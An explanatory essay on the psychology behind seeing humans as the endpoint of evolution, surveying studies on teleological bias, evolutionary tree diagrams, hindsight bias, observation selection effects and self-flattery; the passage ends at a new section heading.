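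Preston and Shin made some allowance for this in later studies. In their fourth study, 491 participants read a short description of how the ozone layer formed, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it had developed to protect humans, pigs, dogs, birds, cows and giraffes. Some descriptions also explained whom the ozone layer protects from ultraviolet radiation.

| Benefit in the description | Agreement for humans | Agreement for other animals | Gap |
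|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 2.95 | 0.71 |
| Protects humans | 4.57 | 2.86 | 1.71 |
| Protects land-dwelling animals | 4.30 | 3.95 | 0.35 |

Much of the bias seems to come from what people happen to be thinking about. Most participants already knew that the ozone layer blocks harmful radiation, and they had presumably heard about it in connection with sunburn and skin cancer in humans rather than in cows. Reminding participants that other animals also benefit closed about half of the gap. An earlier study of 438 people, which used a reminder about giraffes, had a similar result.

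The fifth study asked about Jupiter's gravity, which draws in comets and asteroids that might otherwise hit Earth. Few people know this, and Preston and Shin excluded anyone who had heard of it, leaving 419 participants. On average, participants rated the idea that Jupiter's gravity developed to protect humans at 3.35, and the same idea about cows, bears, ducks and other animals at 2.24. Prior knowledge can't explain that difference. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, though, so the typical participant rejected both ideas, but rejected the one about humans less firmly.

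Religion explains only part of the bias. Religious participants agreed with more of the purpose statements in every study. In the first two studies, the gap between humans and other animals was the same size for religious and non-religious people. In the last three, it was larger among religious people, but non-religious people showed it too. Time pressure did not change the bias in the one study that included it, so there is no sign that people notice the bias and try to correct it.

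These experiments come closer than the timed test to the claim that evolution was aimed at humans, because they concern purposes that single out humans. Such purposes resemble the old Christian teaching that God made the world chiefly for humankind. But believing that the world exists for our benefit is different from believing that evolution was heading for us. Someone could think that the ozone layer is there to protect people and have no opinion about how people arose.

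Preston and Shin suggest that the bias comes partly from attention and partly from people considering human survival more important than the survival of other species. They didn't test the second source directly. If they're right, what looks like a belief about purpose is partly a belief that humans rank above other species. The gap that remained after the reminder about land animals is consistent with this, but it could also have remained because one short passage can't undo years of hearing about sunscreen.

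### What humans are for

In the experiments with oxygen and ozone, humans benefit from nature's purposes. People also believe that humans have a purpose of their own. For *The Moral Consequences of Teleological Beliefs About the Human Species*, Lewry, Kelemen and Lombrozo (2023) gave 101 American adults 25 statements about why humans exist, mixed in with many others. On average, participants marked 43% of the 25 as true. They accepted statements about reproduction most often, at 63%. They accepted statements that humans exist to help others, to live fulfilling lives, to improve society or to look after the environment between 36% and 41% of the time.

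Although 95% of the group accepted at least one of the 25 statements, accepting just one was enough to be counted. The 43% figure is better evidence, because the same people accepted far fewer of the plainly false statements on the list.

The popularity of statements about reproduction is hard to interpret. "Humans exist to procreate and perpetuate the species" could be a belief about the meaning of human life, or a clumsy way of saying that natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, which applies equally to mosquitoes. The statements about caring for the earth are more interesting here because they can't be a confused account of biology. Someone who accepts both them and evolution is close to holding the aim claim without the rank claim, like the believer who thinks God wanted humans as caretakers.

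The survey didn't ask whether other species exist for a purpose, but people readily say that they do. In research that Lewry and colleagues cite, American adults agreed with one another that the true purpose of spiders is to spin webs. Saying that humans exist for a purpose may therefore be part of a general habit rather than a sign that people think humans are special.

To find out where beliefs about a species' purpose come from and what they lead to, Lewry and colleagues invented ten alien species and described them to 199 people. Some participants were told that creatures called Kulvaws exist in order to procreate, or that another species exists for no reason. They then judged how immoral it was for a member of the species not to do a particular thing, such as procreate. Being told that this was the species' purpose made them judge the individual more harshly.

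The other participants got the information in reverse. When they learned that it was immoral for Kulvaws not to procreate, they became more likely to say that Kulvaws exist to procreate, and this effect was larger than the first. So people may decide what humans are for partly by considering what they think humans ought to do. Someone who cares about the environment might come to feel that humans exist to look after it, without having any theory of human origins.

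Lewry and colleagues also asked why the aliens had these purposes, or why the actions were wrong, and allowed more than one answer. The most popular answer, at 45%, was that communities of the aliens had set the goals for themselves. Evolution by natural selection came next, at 38%, ahead of any creator. This is one of the few results in this research that directly involve evolution. Many people seem comfortable with the idea that natural selection can give a whole species a purpose, which is close to, but not the same as, believing that natural selection was aiming at that species.

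### Humans as the measure of other animals

The third habit, which is unrelated to purpose, is using humans as the reference point for reasoning about other animals. In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Carey told children about an unfamiliar property inside a person, a dog or a bee, then asked which other living things had it. When the example was a person, four-year-olds assumed that many other animals shared the property, and the more an animal resembled a human, the more likely they were to say it did. They extended the property to few other animals when the example was a dog or a bee. They also reasoned more readily from humans to dogs than from dogs to humans. Older children and adults showed neither pattern.

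Carey concluded that young children understand animals by analogy with people, and only later develop a real concept of biology, in which humans are one animal among many. Her theory implies that everyone starts out human-centred and that some people outgrow this view.

Later studies suggest that this applies mainly to children who grow up in cities. Researchers in the United States compared city children with rural children, some of whom belonged to the Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin. Only the city children reasoned outwards from humans. The rural children, even the youngest, relied on how closely the animals were related. Psychologists at Northwestern University then devised a simpler task that three-year-olds could manage. City five-year-olds preferred to reason from humans, but city three-year-olds showed no such preference.

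If three-year-olds don't have the habit, it can't be where everyone starts. City children probably pick it up from pets, picture books and films in which animals talk and wear clothes, or develop it because they know no other animal as well as people. A child who fishes and keeps chickens knows more kinds of animals to use for comparison.

Adults return to the childhood habit of judging other things by their similarity to humans when they are unsure. *Anthropocentric by Default?* (2018), by Melanie Arenson and John Coley, reports four experiments in which 471 participants judged which living and non-living things had various properties. Time pressure didn't make their answers more human-centred, which it should have done if adults were holding the habit back. But participants consistently relied on similarity to humans when the property was unfamiliar. Arenson and Coley conclude that people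 choose this strategy when they don't know the answer.

Using humans as a guide to other species is quite reasonable. Most people know more about the human body than about any other, and a guess based on what they know best will often be right. A person who has no idea whether octopuses feel pain, for example, can start from what they know about pain in humans.

Sorting living things by how much they resemble one species always puts them in a line. A line that starts from humans runs through chimpanzees, dogs and fish to worms, which is roughly the ladder of beings. A line that starts from honeybees would have bumblebees and wasps near the top and humans a long way down. Each line shows how closely other species resemble the first one, but not which species is highest. Someone who always starts from humans could easily mistake similarity to us for higher rank. No experiment here tested whether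 people make that mistake, but it would explain why "more highly evolved than worms" seems so obvious to many people.

### A difference in kind

Arranging living things in a line by resemblance still puts humans on the same line as the rest. Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ in kind from all other animals. It seems to draw on another habit, the assumption that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Psychologists call this essentialism. It works well enough in daily life, since a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. But it makes evolution harder to understand, because natural selection depends on differences between individuals, which an essentialist regards as minor departures from the true type. It also makes the borders between species look sharp and permanent.

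Some people leave humans out when they think about the natural world. *Are humans part of the natural world* (Pizza and Kelemen, 2023) suggests that this may reflect an essentialist assumption that the human category is unlike all others and needs special treatment. This assumption gives people a reason to rank humans above other animals, or at least to leave them out of the comparison. However, someone might think humans are different in kind without thinking they are superior, and might even believe that nothing has been worse for the planet.

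Coley and the biologist Kimberly Tanner argue that many of the mistakes students make in biology, including some that seem unrelated, come from three habits of thought, namely thinking in terms of purpose, thinking in terms of essences, and human-centred thinking. They gave 137 undergraduates six common misconceptions and asked them to explain why they agreed or disagreed. Students often agreed, and their explanations often relied on one of the three habits. Specific habits also tended to accompany the misconceptions that Coley and Tanner had expected them to produce. These links were stronger among biology students than among students of other subjects.

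Together, the three habits could produce something very like the belief that humans are the endpoint of evolution. Humans would have a nature of their own, other life would seem more or less advanced according to how close it came to that nature, and coming closer would seem to serve a purpose. But the habits don't always occur together. Lewry and colleagues also measured essentialism, and participants who scored high on it were no more likely than others to believe that humans exist for a purpose. Belief in human purpose was associated with religious belief and, even more strongly, with a sense of nature as a powerful being. It seems safer to treat the habits as separate influences that contribute to the same view in some people.

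### What teaching changes

Ordinary science education seems to make students less likely to accept false purpose-based explanations. In the Beijing study, students who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer of them. Some instructors have also taught students about the habit of explaining nature by purpose. One professor at a public college in the south-eastern United States did this in a course on evolution and human health. Lectures compared purpose-based accounts of the giraffe's neck, upright walking and the growth of the human brain with accounts based on natural selection. In quizzes, students identified purpose-based statements and rewrote them.

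The 48 students who completed the surveys rated their agreement with false claims about purpose at 3.0 out of 5 before the course and 2.0 after it. Agreement fell for all but two of them. Their scores on a test of natural selection rose from 9.0 to 10.3 out of 14, and they became somewhat more accepting of evolution. None of these measures changed significantly in the same professor's physiology class.

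The physiology class had no lessons on evolution, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the exercises about purpose from that of ordinary evolution teaching. The survey also used the kind of sentence that students had spent weeks learning to spot, and by the end they all knew which answers the professor thought were right. Their written reflections suggest that many had learned to notice when they were attributing a purpose to evolution but still tended to do it. In these reflections, 71% said that they still struggled to think about evolution without a purpose, and one student found it "very easy to think of evolution as having a purpose and direction".

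The surveys from this course didn't cover whether students put humans at the centre of nature, a tendency that may need different teaching. Preston and Shin's passage about land-dwelling animals took a minute to read and halved the gap between humans and other species, mainly by persuading people that the ozone layer had developed to protect other animals as well. Agreement rose for pigs and cows but also for humans, so readers had become less human-centred and more inclined to see a purpose in nature.

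## Why does the history of life look as if it led to us?

Even people who never explain nature by purposes could see a path to humans in the history of life, because everyone who studies that history looks back on it from our own place in it. Looking back from the present can, in several ways, make the history seem to have a direction. Most of these would work equally well for any other species that studied its own past.

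### Five apes and sixteen drawings

Biologists draw evolutionary trees partly to avoid presenting evolution as a ladder, but readers often see a ladder in them anyway. An evolutionary tree shows which species share more recent common ancestors. In a tree of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and gibbons, humans and chimpanzees share the most recent one. Further back, their line joins the gorilla line, then the orangutan line and finally the gibbon line, so the tree has four branching points.

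An illustrator can swap the two branches at any branching point of an evolutionary tree without changing who is related to whom. A tree of five apes has four branching points, so it can be drawn in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally correct ways. One drawing reads, from left to right, gibbon, orangutan, gorilla, chimpanzee, human, which looks like a progression toward humans. Another reads gibbon, gorilla, human, chimpanzee, orangutan, with no apparent progression.

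Humans are at an edge only if all four choices put the other apes on the same side of them, which happens in two of the 16 drawings, once at each edge. In six drawings, humans are exactly in the middle. Gibbons are at an edge in all 16 because their branch separates first, so they would have a stronger claim than humans if the edge were the place of honour.

In *Introduction to the Tree of Life* (2025), the biologist Kevin Omland explains that one axis of an evolutionary tree shows time and that the order of species along the other "generally means nothing".

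When several drawings of an evolutionary tree are equivalent, illustrators tend to choose one that puts humans towards the right. The biologist Hanno Sandvik measured how far to the right humans stood in the trees of two textbooks. Sandvik picked books that classify animals strictly by common descent, because their authors could be expected to take the most care. Humans still stood towards the right much more often than chance would explain.

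This may be a convention rather than a belief about rank. Omland says that almost all biology textbooks, including the one he teaches from, start with bacteria and end with humans, and an illustrator may follow the order of the chapters. He starts his own book with humans and works outwards only because his readers are human, and the same approach could start with any other species.

### What the illustrator leaves out

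The order of the tips is one thing that can make a tree point towards humans. O'Hara (1992) describes several others in *Telling the Tree*, such as removing the side branches. A mural called the "Tower of Time", at the National Museum of Natural History in Washington, was meant to illustrate the whole history of life, but it ran from a ball of single-celled organisms at the bottom to three human faces at the top.

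The history of life also looks as if it led to us when we draw our own part of the evolutionary tree in more detail than the rest. Any large tree has to leave out detail to fit on a page, and O'Hara calculates that even a perfectly symmetrical tree of only 16 species can be simplified in 676 ways. A tree with separate branches for humans, chimpanzees and gorillas but a single branch for all the insects is accurate, yet it makes life seem to branch mainly in our direction. O'Hara compares such trees to joke maps of the world as a New Yorker sees it.

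The same choice can make particular animals look primitive. UMBC, the university in Maryland where Omland works, gives the example of the koala, a marsupial. A tree of placental mammals, the group that includes humans, often has one or two marsupials for comparison, placed low on the page. A tree of marsupials may include humans for comparison and place them low on the page instead.

Protestant and Catholic historians of Britain, for example, can partly correct this kind of slant in each other's work. But historians of life are all human, so, as O'Hara remarks, no other species is writing a rival account.

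### What readers see in a tree

Phillips, Novick and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive Effects of Diagrammatic Format and Teleological Beliefs on Tree Thinking*, tested whether the position of humans in an evolutionary tree affects what readers conclude. They showed 112 Vanderbilt University students two trees of nine species each and asked which species was the most highly evolved. One tree included humans and the other honeybees. Some students saw humans at the end of the row of species and honeybees in the middle, and the rest saw the reverse.

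When humans were at the end of the diagram, 52% of the students called them the most highly evolved, compared with 20% when they were in the middle. Only two students chose the honeybee, even though it also appeared at the end, so being at the end can't create the belief by itself. The students already ranked humans highest, and the layout made it easier to read that ranking into the diagram. One student pointed out that humans "are the last animal in the chart". Another thought that humans had to be the most highly evolved however the diagram was drawn.

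The layout had its strongest effect when the species formed a column with humans at the top. In that version, 92% of the students with little background in biology chose humans. Only 6% of the whole group gave the correct answer, that the tree doesn't show any species to be more evolved than another. But the question was leading. Students were asked which species was the most highly evolved, and they may well have assumed that one of them was.

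Forty-two of the students, all from a course on evolution, took the test again after two days of lessons on how to read evolutionary trees. The share who called humans the most highly evolved fell from 17% to 5%, or from about seven students to two. All of them had seen humans at the end of the tree. The drop is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny and there was no comparison group.

Other research suggests that people have to learn how to read trees and that teaching helps. In *Tree thinking cannot taken for granted* (2008), Sandvik gave questionnaires to undergraduate and graduate biology students, and none interpreted a simple tree correctly. *Fostering 21st-Century Evolutionary Reasoning* reports a trial of a special curriculum with 117 American undergraduates. On a surprise test five to six weeks later, those who took it had improved more than those who had the usual lessons, by a medium-sized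 margin. Different lecturers taught the two groups, which may explain some of the difference. In *Thinking on your feet*, a smaller experiment with 52 people, those who learned through movement or several senses at once read trees better than those who learned by sight alone.

People who read evolutionary trees correctly may still rank some species as more evolved than others. Participants in *evALLution*, a tree-of-life activity for people with visual impairments, were asked whether mammals are more evolved than fish. Scores on this question seemed to be low before and after the activity. The designers suspect their own layout, in which someone who started at the root reached the human branch last.

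### The last twig on the bush

A tree can also resemble a ladder because most of its branches have died out. Stephen Jay Gould made this argument about horses in a 1987 essay, "Life's Little Joke". Horse fossils form a dense bush. At times a dozen or more kinds of horse lived in North America at once, some with three toes and some much smaller than their ancestors. Nearly all of these lines are extinct, and the only survivors are the horses, asses and zebras of a single genus. Museums and textbooks used to present the horse as the classic case of evolutionary progress, starting about 55 million years ago with *Hyracotherium*, a dog-sized animal with several toes on each foot, and ending with the large, single-toed modern horse.

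Tracing a living species back through its ancestors normally gives a single line, because a species usually has one parent species. Side branches appear only when someone follows the tree forwards, from an ancestor to all its descendants. Every living species is therefore at the end of a line that seems to lead straight to it.

When only one lineage in a group survives, people easily mistake its history for the history of the whole group. They rarely make this mistake with groups that have many survivors. There are more than 1,400 living species of bat, and no museum has a row of fossils leading to the final one. The joke in Gould's title is that the groups people choose as examples of progress are the ones that have nearly died out.

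Humans, like horses, are what remains of a group that was once more varied. Several species of our upright-walking relatives once lived at the same time, including *Paranthropus*, which had enormous grinding teeth. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and had a brain roughly the size of a chimpanzee's, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago. If it had been the only survivor, the family's history would not look like a climb towards large brains.

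The extinction of the other branches makes our path look like the only one there was, but it doesn't explain why brains grew along it. Horses in the surviving line really did lose toes, and brains in ours really did grow, roughly tripling in size over about three million years. Brains also grew large in the Neanderthals, who were on a side branch.

### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read a 150-word passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then used the passage to estimate how probable each of four outcomes had been.

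One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read the passage with a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the real one, which was false for three of them. These are the average estimates for the war, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
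| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, some with other events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more probable than other students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected which facts they considered important. Students who read that the British won gave great weight to British officers having learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won gave it much less.

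In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they didn't know the ending. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of others who didn't know it. Knowing the ending still raised the estimates by 9.2 points in the second experiment and 8.7 in the third, only slightly less than before. The students either didn't notice the ending's influence or couldn't undo it.

Something similar could easily happen with the history of life. The small mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs now seem important because we know that an asteroid would kill most of the dinosaurs and that humans would descend from some of those mammals. A visitor to Earth 70 million years ago would have had no obvious reason to pick them out. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who said that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".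 Fischhoff also compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

Later research suggests that the bias is often modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the original experiments, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the ending, although combining all the comparisons gave a very small effect in the expected direction.

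Hindsight bias probably adds to the feeling that humans were bound to appear, but the effect is probably too small to produce that feeling alone. A direct test would be difficult because it needs a comparison group of people who don't know that humans exist. The closest substitute might be to give readers a description of life on an invented planet, with different endings for different readers.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake, as Fischhoff acknowledged. Someone who had seen four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could reasonably put the Gurkhas' chances above 50% after they won a fifth. The appearance of humans might seem to count in the same way, as one piece of evidence that evolution tends to produce intelligence.

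### A question that only intelligent species ask

Our own existence can't show how often intelligence evolves, because we couldn't have observed anything else. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in a billion, but in a universe large enough for it to have evolved somewhere anyway. In both cases, everyone who wonders how common intelligence is lives on a planet where it evolved, so the fact that we do can't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

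The appearance that life led to us is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them. The effect applies to lineages as well as planets. Any species able to ask where it came from will find that its ancestors led to intelligence, however unlikely that was. A related effect makes each person's family history look unusually lucky, because none of their ancestors in nearly four billion years died without offspring, though the same is true of every mosquito.

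In 2012 Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this point to an argument about AI. Several writers had claimed that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so before too long. Shulman and Bostrom replied that evolution's success on Earth doesn't show how hard the task was, because evolution might have failed on a vast number of other planets where nobody would exist to observe the failure.

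One way they tried to repair the argument was by looking at other animals. The selection effect guarantees intelligence in our own line, but not in crows or octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, and both lines have since evolved large brains and the ability to solve problems. This suggests that the evolution of an animal as clever as an octopus from such a creature isn't extraordinarily unlikely.

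The evidence from octopuses applies to only part of the evolution of human intelligence. Humans and octopuses share the history from the first cells to their common ancestor, so comparing them can't show how hard those early steps were. The comparison also provides little evidence about how hard it is to get from an octopus to a species that builds telescopes, which only one lineage has become. Shulman and Bostrom also considered the timing of events on Earth, including the physicist Brandon Carter's hard-steps model.

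What we can infer from our own origin depends partly on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Our origin then gives us no reason to prefer one-in-a-thousand odds of a planet producing observers over one-in-a-billion odds, because in either case every observer is on a planet that produced them.

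According to the rival self-indication assumption, the fact that we exist favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. The easier hypothesis implies a million times as many successful planets, so our existence very strongly favours it. This would largely rescue the argument that intelligence evolves easily. But the assumption also favours any theory on which the universe has vastly more inhabitants, whatever the astronomical evidence, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

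The selection effect removes the simplest reason for thinking that evolution was heading toward us, which is that it produced us. It doesn't show that human intelligence was an unlikely accident or that evolution had no aim.

### Expecting the change to stop

Looking back may also distort people's expectations of the future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's original paper, warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who think past events were predictable may expect few surprises to come.

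In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described a pattern they called the end of history illusion. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the previous ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both covered the years from 30 to 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

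The pattern also appeared in what people said they would pay. On average, participants would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

Critics have questioned whether this is an illusion about the future, because the predictions and the memories came from different people, and the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues answered with data from an American study that had measured people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The actual changes were closer to what some of Quoidbach's participants remembered than to what others predicted.

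A harder problem is that people can sensibly predict no change even when they expect to change. Someone who expects to become either more or less outgoing, but doesn't know which, might reasonably give their present level as the best guess, and the survey would count that as a prediction of no change. This objection applies less easily to the bands, since people who expect their tastes to change shouldn't pay extra to see this year's favourite.

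All of this research is about how individuals expect to change. The surveys don't show that people underestimate how much humans or other animals will evolve, so extending the findings to species is an analogy. But one explanation suggested by Quoidbach and colleagues could apply to both. People find change easier to remember than to imagine, they proposed, and mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for a sign that it is unlikely. People can see evidence of past evolution in fossils and museum displays but have nothing similar for future evolution, so they might easily feel that evolution is over.

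The analogy is weakest on timescales, because a person can change a great deal in ten years and a species usually can't. Someone who predicts that natural selection will leave human brains much as they are for the next few centuries will probably be right, but that is very little evidence about the next ten million years.

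## How much of the belief is self-flattery?

Hindsight and the habit of explaining nature by purpose could lead someone to see humans as the endpoint of evolution even if the idea gave her no pleasure. But the idea is pleasant for humans, and some people may believe it partly for that reason. Sigmund Freud gave the best-known version of this explanation in a 1917 essay on why people disliked psychoanalysis.

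### Three blows to human pride

In an essay translated into English in 1920 as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud argued that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. The third and most painful blow, he said, was his own theory that much of the mind is unconscious and the ego "is not master in its own house".

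Freud thought that people had invented much of the gulf between themselves and animals. Once they dominated other species, they denied that animals could reason and claimed to have immortal souls themselves. He believed that children don't share this conceit, because they aren't surprised when animals talk in fairy tales, and only adults use animal names as insults.

The essay doesn't test any of these claims, and its argument was convenient for Freud because it turned objections to psychoanalysis into signs of hurt pride. His account of the first blow is also doubtful. In medieval cosmology the centre was the lowest place in the universe and the furthest from heaven, and Lovejoy argued in *The Great Chain of Being* that living there was humbling. Freud himself said that people also put the Earth at the centre because they feel no movement under their feet and always see themselves in the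 middle of a circle, which could mislead even someone with no vanity.

Darwin's theory may have hurt human pride less than Freud supposed. People who picture evolution as a climb can accept their animal ancestors and still place themselves at the top. Pride could therefore help explain why people kept ranking species on a ladder after Darwin, although they were also used to doing so.

If pride contributes to the belief in human superiority, the belief should grow stronger when something threatens people's self-regard, and people should prefer standards by which humans do well. On a purely cognitive explanation, the belief comes only from what people know and pay attention to, so learning about other animals should affect it but threats to self-regard should not. In Preston and Shin's ozone experiment, reminding people about other animals reduced their bias towards humans but didn't remove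 it, which fits the cognitive explanation fairly well.

### Humans as the hero

Scientists who study human origins may flatter humans through the kind of story they tell. The anthropologist Misia Landau thought the evolutionary ladder came from a habit of telling stories about the past "in which everything comes out right", which for us means ending with humans. Landau (1985), in *Human Evolution*, quotes two anatomists who wrote that *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early relative of ours, had "travelled well down the road toward full-time bipedality". This makes its walk sound like an unfinished version of ours. Landau preferred the approach of Michael Rose, who asked instead how much humans resemble *afarensis*. He thought its walk suited an animal that covered short distances on the ground and still climbed trees.

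Landau's book *Narratives of Human Evolution* (1991) compared scientific accounts of human evolution with folk tales. As Smocovitis (1993) explains in a review, Landau took her basic plot from Vladimir Propp, who had analysed more than a hundred Russian fairy tales. A humble hero sets out on a journey, receives help from a donor, passes a series of tests and reaches a higher state. In the scientific version, an ape-like creature leaves the trees, is tested by its surroundings, gets what it needs from natural selection, which acts as the donor, and becomes civilised. Landau found this plot in writers from Darwin and Haeckel to fossil hunters of the late twentieth century. They disagreed about the order of events, such as whether upright walking came before large brains, and some made the donor an inner drive instead of natural selection.

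Smocovitis objects that Landau says too little about how fossils limit the stories scientists can tell. This is fair, because our ancestors did start walking upright and their brains did grow. The plot is also so general that it would fit almost any lineage that survived hardship. Someone could tell the history of whales in the same way, with a small land animal as the humble hero. The plot therefore can't explain why humans are usually the hero. Vanity is one possible reason, but so is ordinary curiosity about one's own ancestors, which also leads people to research their own family history first.

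The hero story also appears in novels about Neanderthals. *Close encounters of a human kind* (Peeters, Soressi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which modern humans enter unknown territory and overcome the Neanderthals because they can change and their rivals can't. In H. G. Wells's "The Grisly Folk" (1921), the Neanderthals are monsters who prey on children. William Golding's *The Inheritors* (1955) makes them gentle and the modern humans their killers, which shows that a writer can describe human victory without admiring the victors.

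Genetic research published in 2010 suggested that Neanderthals had interbred with our ancestors, and scientists now generally regard them as fundamentally human. Yet Peeters and colleagues note that the search for what sets us apart from them has continued. They quote the anthropologist Matt Cartmill, who wrote that "we want our origin myths to confirm that human beings are special". Pride would explain why people look for a new difference whenever an old one disappears. But scientists also have a good reason to keep looking, since they want to know why our ancestors survived and Neanderthals didn't.

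### Better than average

Evidence that individuals flatter themselves is much stronger. In one survey, 94% of American university teachers rated their own work as above average. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. People rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer, which is a fairly large margin, and the effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities.

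Some of this has nothing to do with vanity. When people compare themselves with others, they think mostly about themselves, whom they know best. They therefore tend to rate themselves above average at things most people can do and below average at rare skills such as juggling, although most other people can't juggle either. Vanity doesn't explain those low ratings, or why people rate even randomly chosen strangers as better than the average member of a group.

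But Zell and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people given bad news about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people given no news. This is what we would expect if people wanted to protect their self-regard. Zell and colleagues think both kinds of cause contribute, and note that people might also respond to bad news by looking for confirmation of what they already believed about themselves.

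The bias is larger for vague traits, which people can define in ways that suit them. People who see themselves as ambitious tend to say a good leader needs ambition, while those who see themselves as friendly tend to stress friendliness. Punctuality is harder to redefine, and people show no clear bias when they rate their own.

In *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (1995), Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman tested whether pride causes these self-serving definitions. They asked 32 students to read about a successful therapist and rate how much each of her characteristics, such as being the youngest child or having good grades, had helped her. Half the students expected to play a therapist in front of others, and the rest expected only to watch. Those expecting to perform rated the characteristics they shared with her as more important than those they didn't, by about half a standard deviation.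 The observers showed no such preference.

In a second experiment, 24 students took an easy or a very hard version of what they believed was a test of intellectual ability. They then judged which characteristics had helped somebody stay married for 25 years. Students who had done badly on the test favoured their own characteristics by 0.67 standard deviations, while those who had done well favoured them by only 0.11. In a third experiment, with 20 students, only those who had failed rated people similar to themselves more highly than people unlike them.

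These results fit the motivational explanation well, because the researchers assigned students to each condition at random and only the threat to their self-regard differed. But the samples were tiny, and the main result in each experiment only just reached statistical significance. The experiments are reasonable evidence that pride can affect people's standards, but poor evidence of how much it usually does.

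### Choosing the yardstick

"Highly evolved" is at least as vague as "a good leader". It could mean fast, numerous, long-lasting or well adapted to a particular place, and humans would not come first by most of these standards. People normally choose intelligence, the standard that suits us best, which looks much like an ambitious person deciding that leadership requires ambition.

People could also choose intelligence as the standard for ranking species without wanting to flatter themselves. They need intelligence to ask how species rank, and it has given humans enormous power over other species. Medieval thinkers also ranked beings partly by their power to reason, but they put angels above humans, so they probably didn't choose that standard only to put themselves at the top.

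The experiments by Dunning and colleagues compared individuals, so applying their findings to species is an analogy. A direct test might have some participants read that an animal had beaten humans at an important mental task, then have all participants rate how much different traits matter to being highly evolved. If pride guides the choice of traits, those who read about the animal should give more weight than the others to traits still unique to humans. In a similar test with machines, reading about AI advances made people rate distinctively human traits as more essential to being human, a result called the AI Effect.

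### Humans first

Psychologists have also tested whether people value humans more because they think humans are more intelligent. If that were the only reason, people would value an equally intelligent animal just as much. For *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues recruited 2,217 Americans for six studies and analysed the answers of 1,919 participants.

Participants in the first study were given descriptions of chimpanzees and cognitively impaired people, including how advanced each individual's mental capacities were. They then chose who should receive a life-saving medicine. When a human and a chimpanzee had the same capacities, more than three quarters chose the human. Even when the chimpanzee's capacities were greater, 66% chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee.

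Later studies included fictional chimpanzees that scientists had made as intelligent as ordinary people, or more so, and fictional aliens called Atlans. These were the average results.

| Choice | Human | Either | Other individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or equally intelligent chimpanzee | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Human or more intelligent chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human or alien from a species as intelligent as humans | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
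| Human or alien from a less intelligent species | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Human or monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

Majorities chose humans over more intelligent chimpanzees and over aliens from an equally intelligent species, but neither majority was statistically distinguishable from half. Still, far more people chose the human than the alternative, so belief in our greater intelligence can't be the only reason people put humans first. It does seem to be part of the reason, because people preferred humans less strongly when the chimpanzee was more intelligent.

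Participants also gave intelligence more weight when judging another species than when judging humans. In the study with enhanced chimpanzees, 62% would save the more intelligent of two chimpanzees, but only 51% would save the more intelligent of two humans. This resembles the self-serving standards in Dunning's experiments. A kinder explanation is that people have learned to treat all humans as equal, however intelligent they are.

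Some participants lowered their opinion of the chimpanzees instead. In the first study, Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities below those of the matching humans, even though the instructions said they were the same. The researchers note that this may be motivated reasoning, though some of the 41 may not have believed the story. They cite other research that found people are more inclined to deny that an animal can suffer if they think of it as food rather than as a pet. The motive there is probably a wish to eat meat with a clear conscience rather than pride.

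### Ranking people on the same ladder

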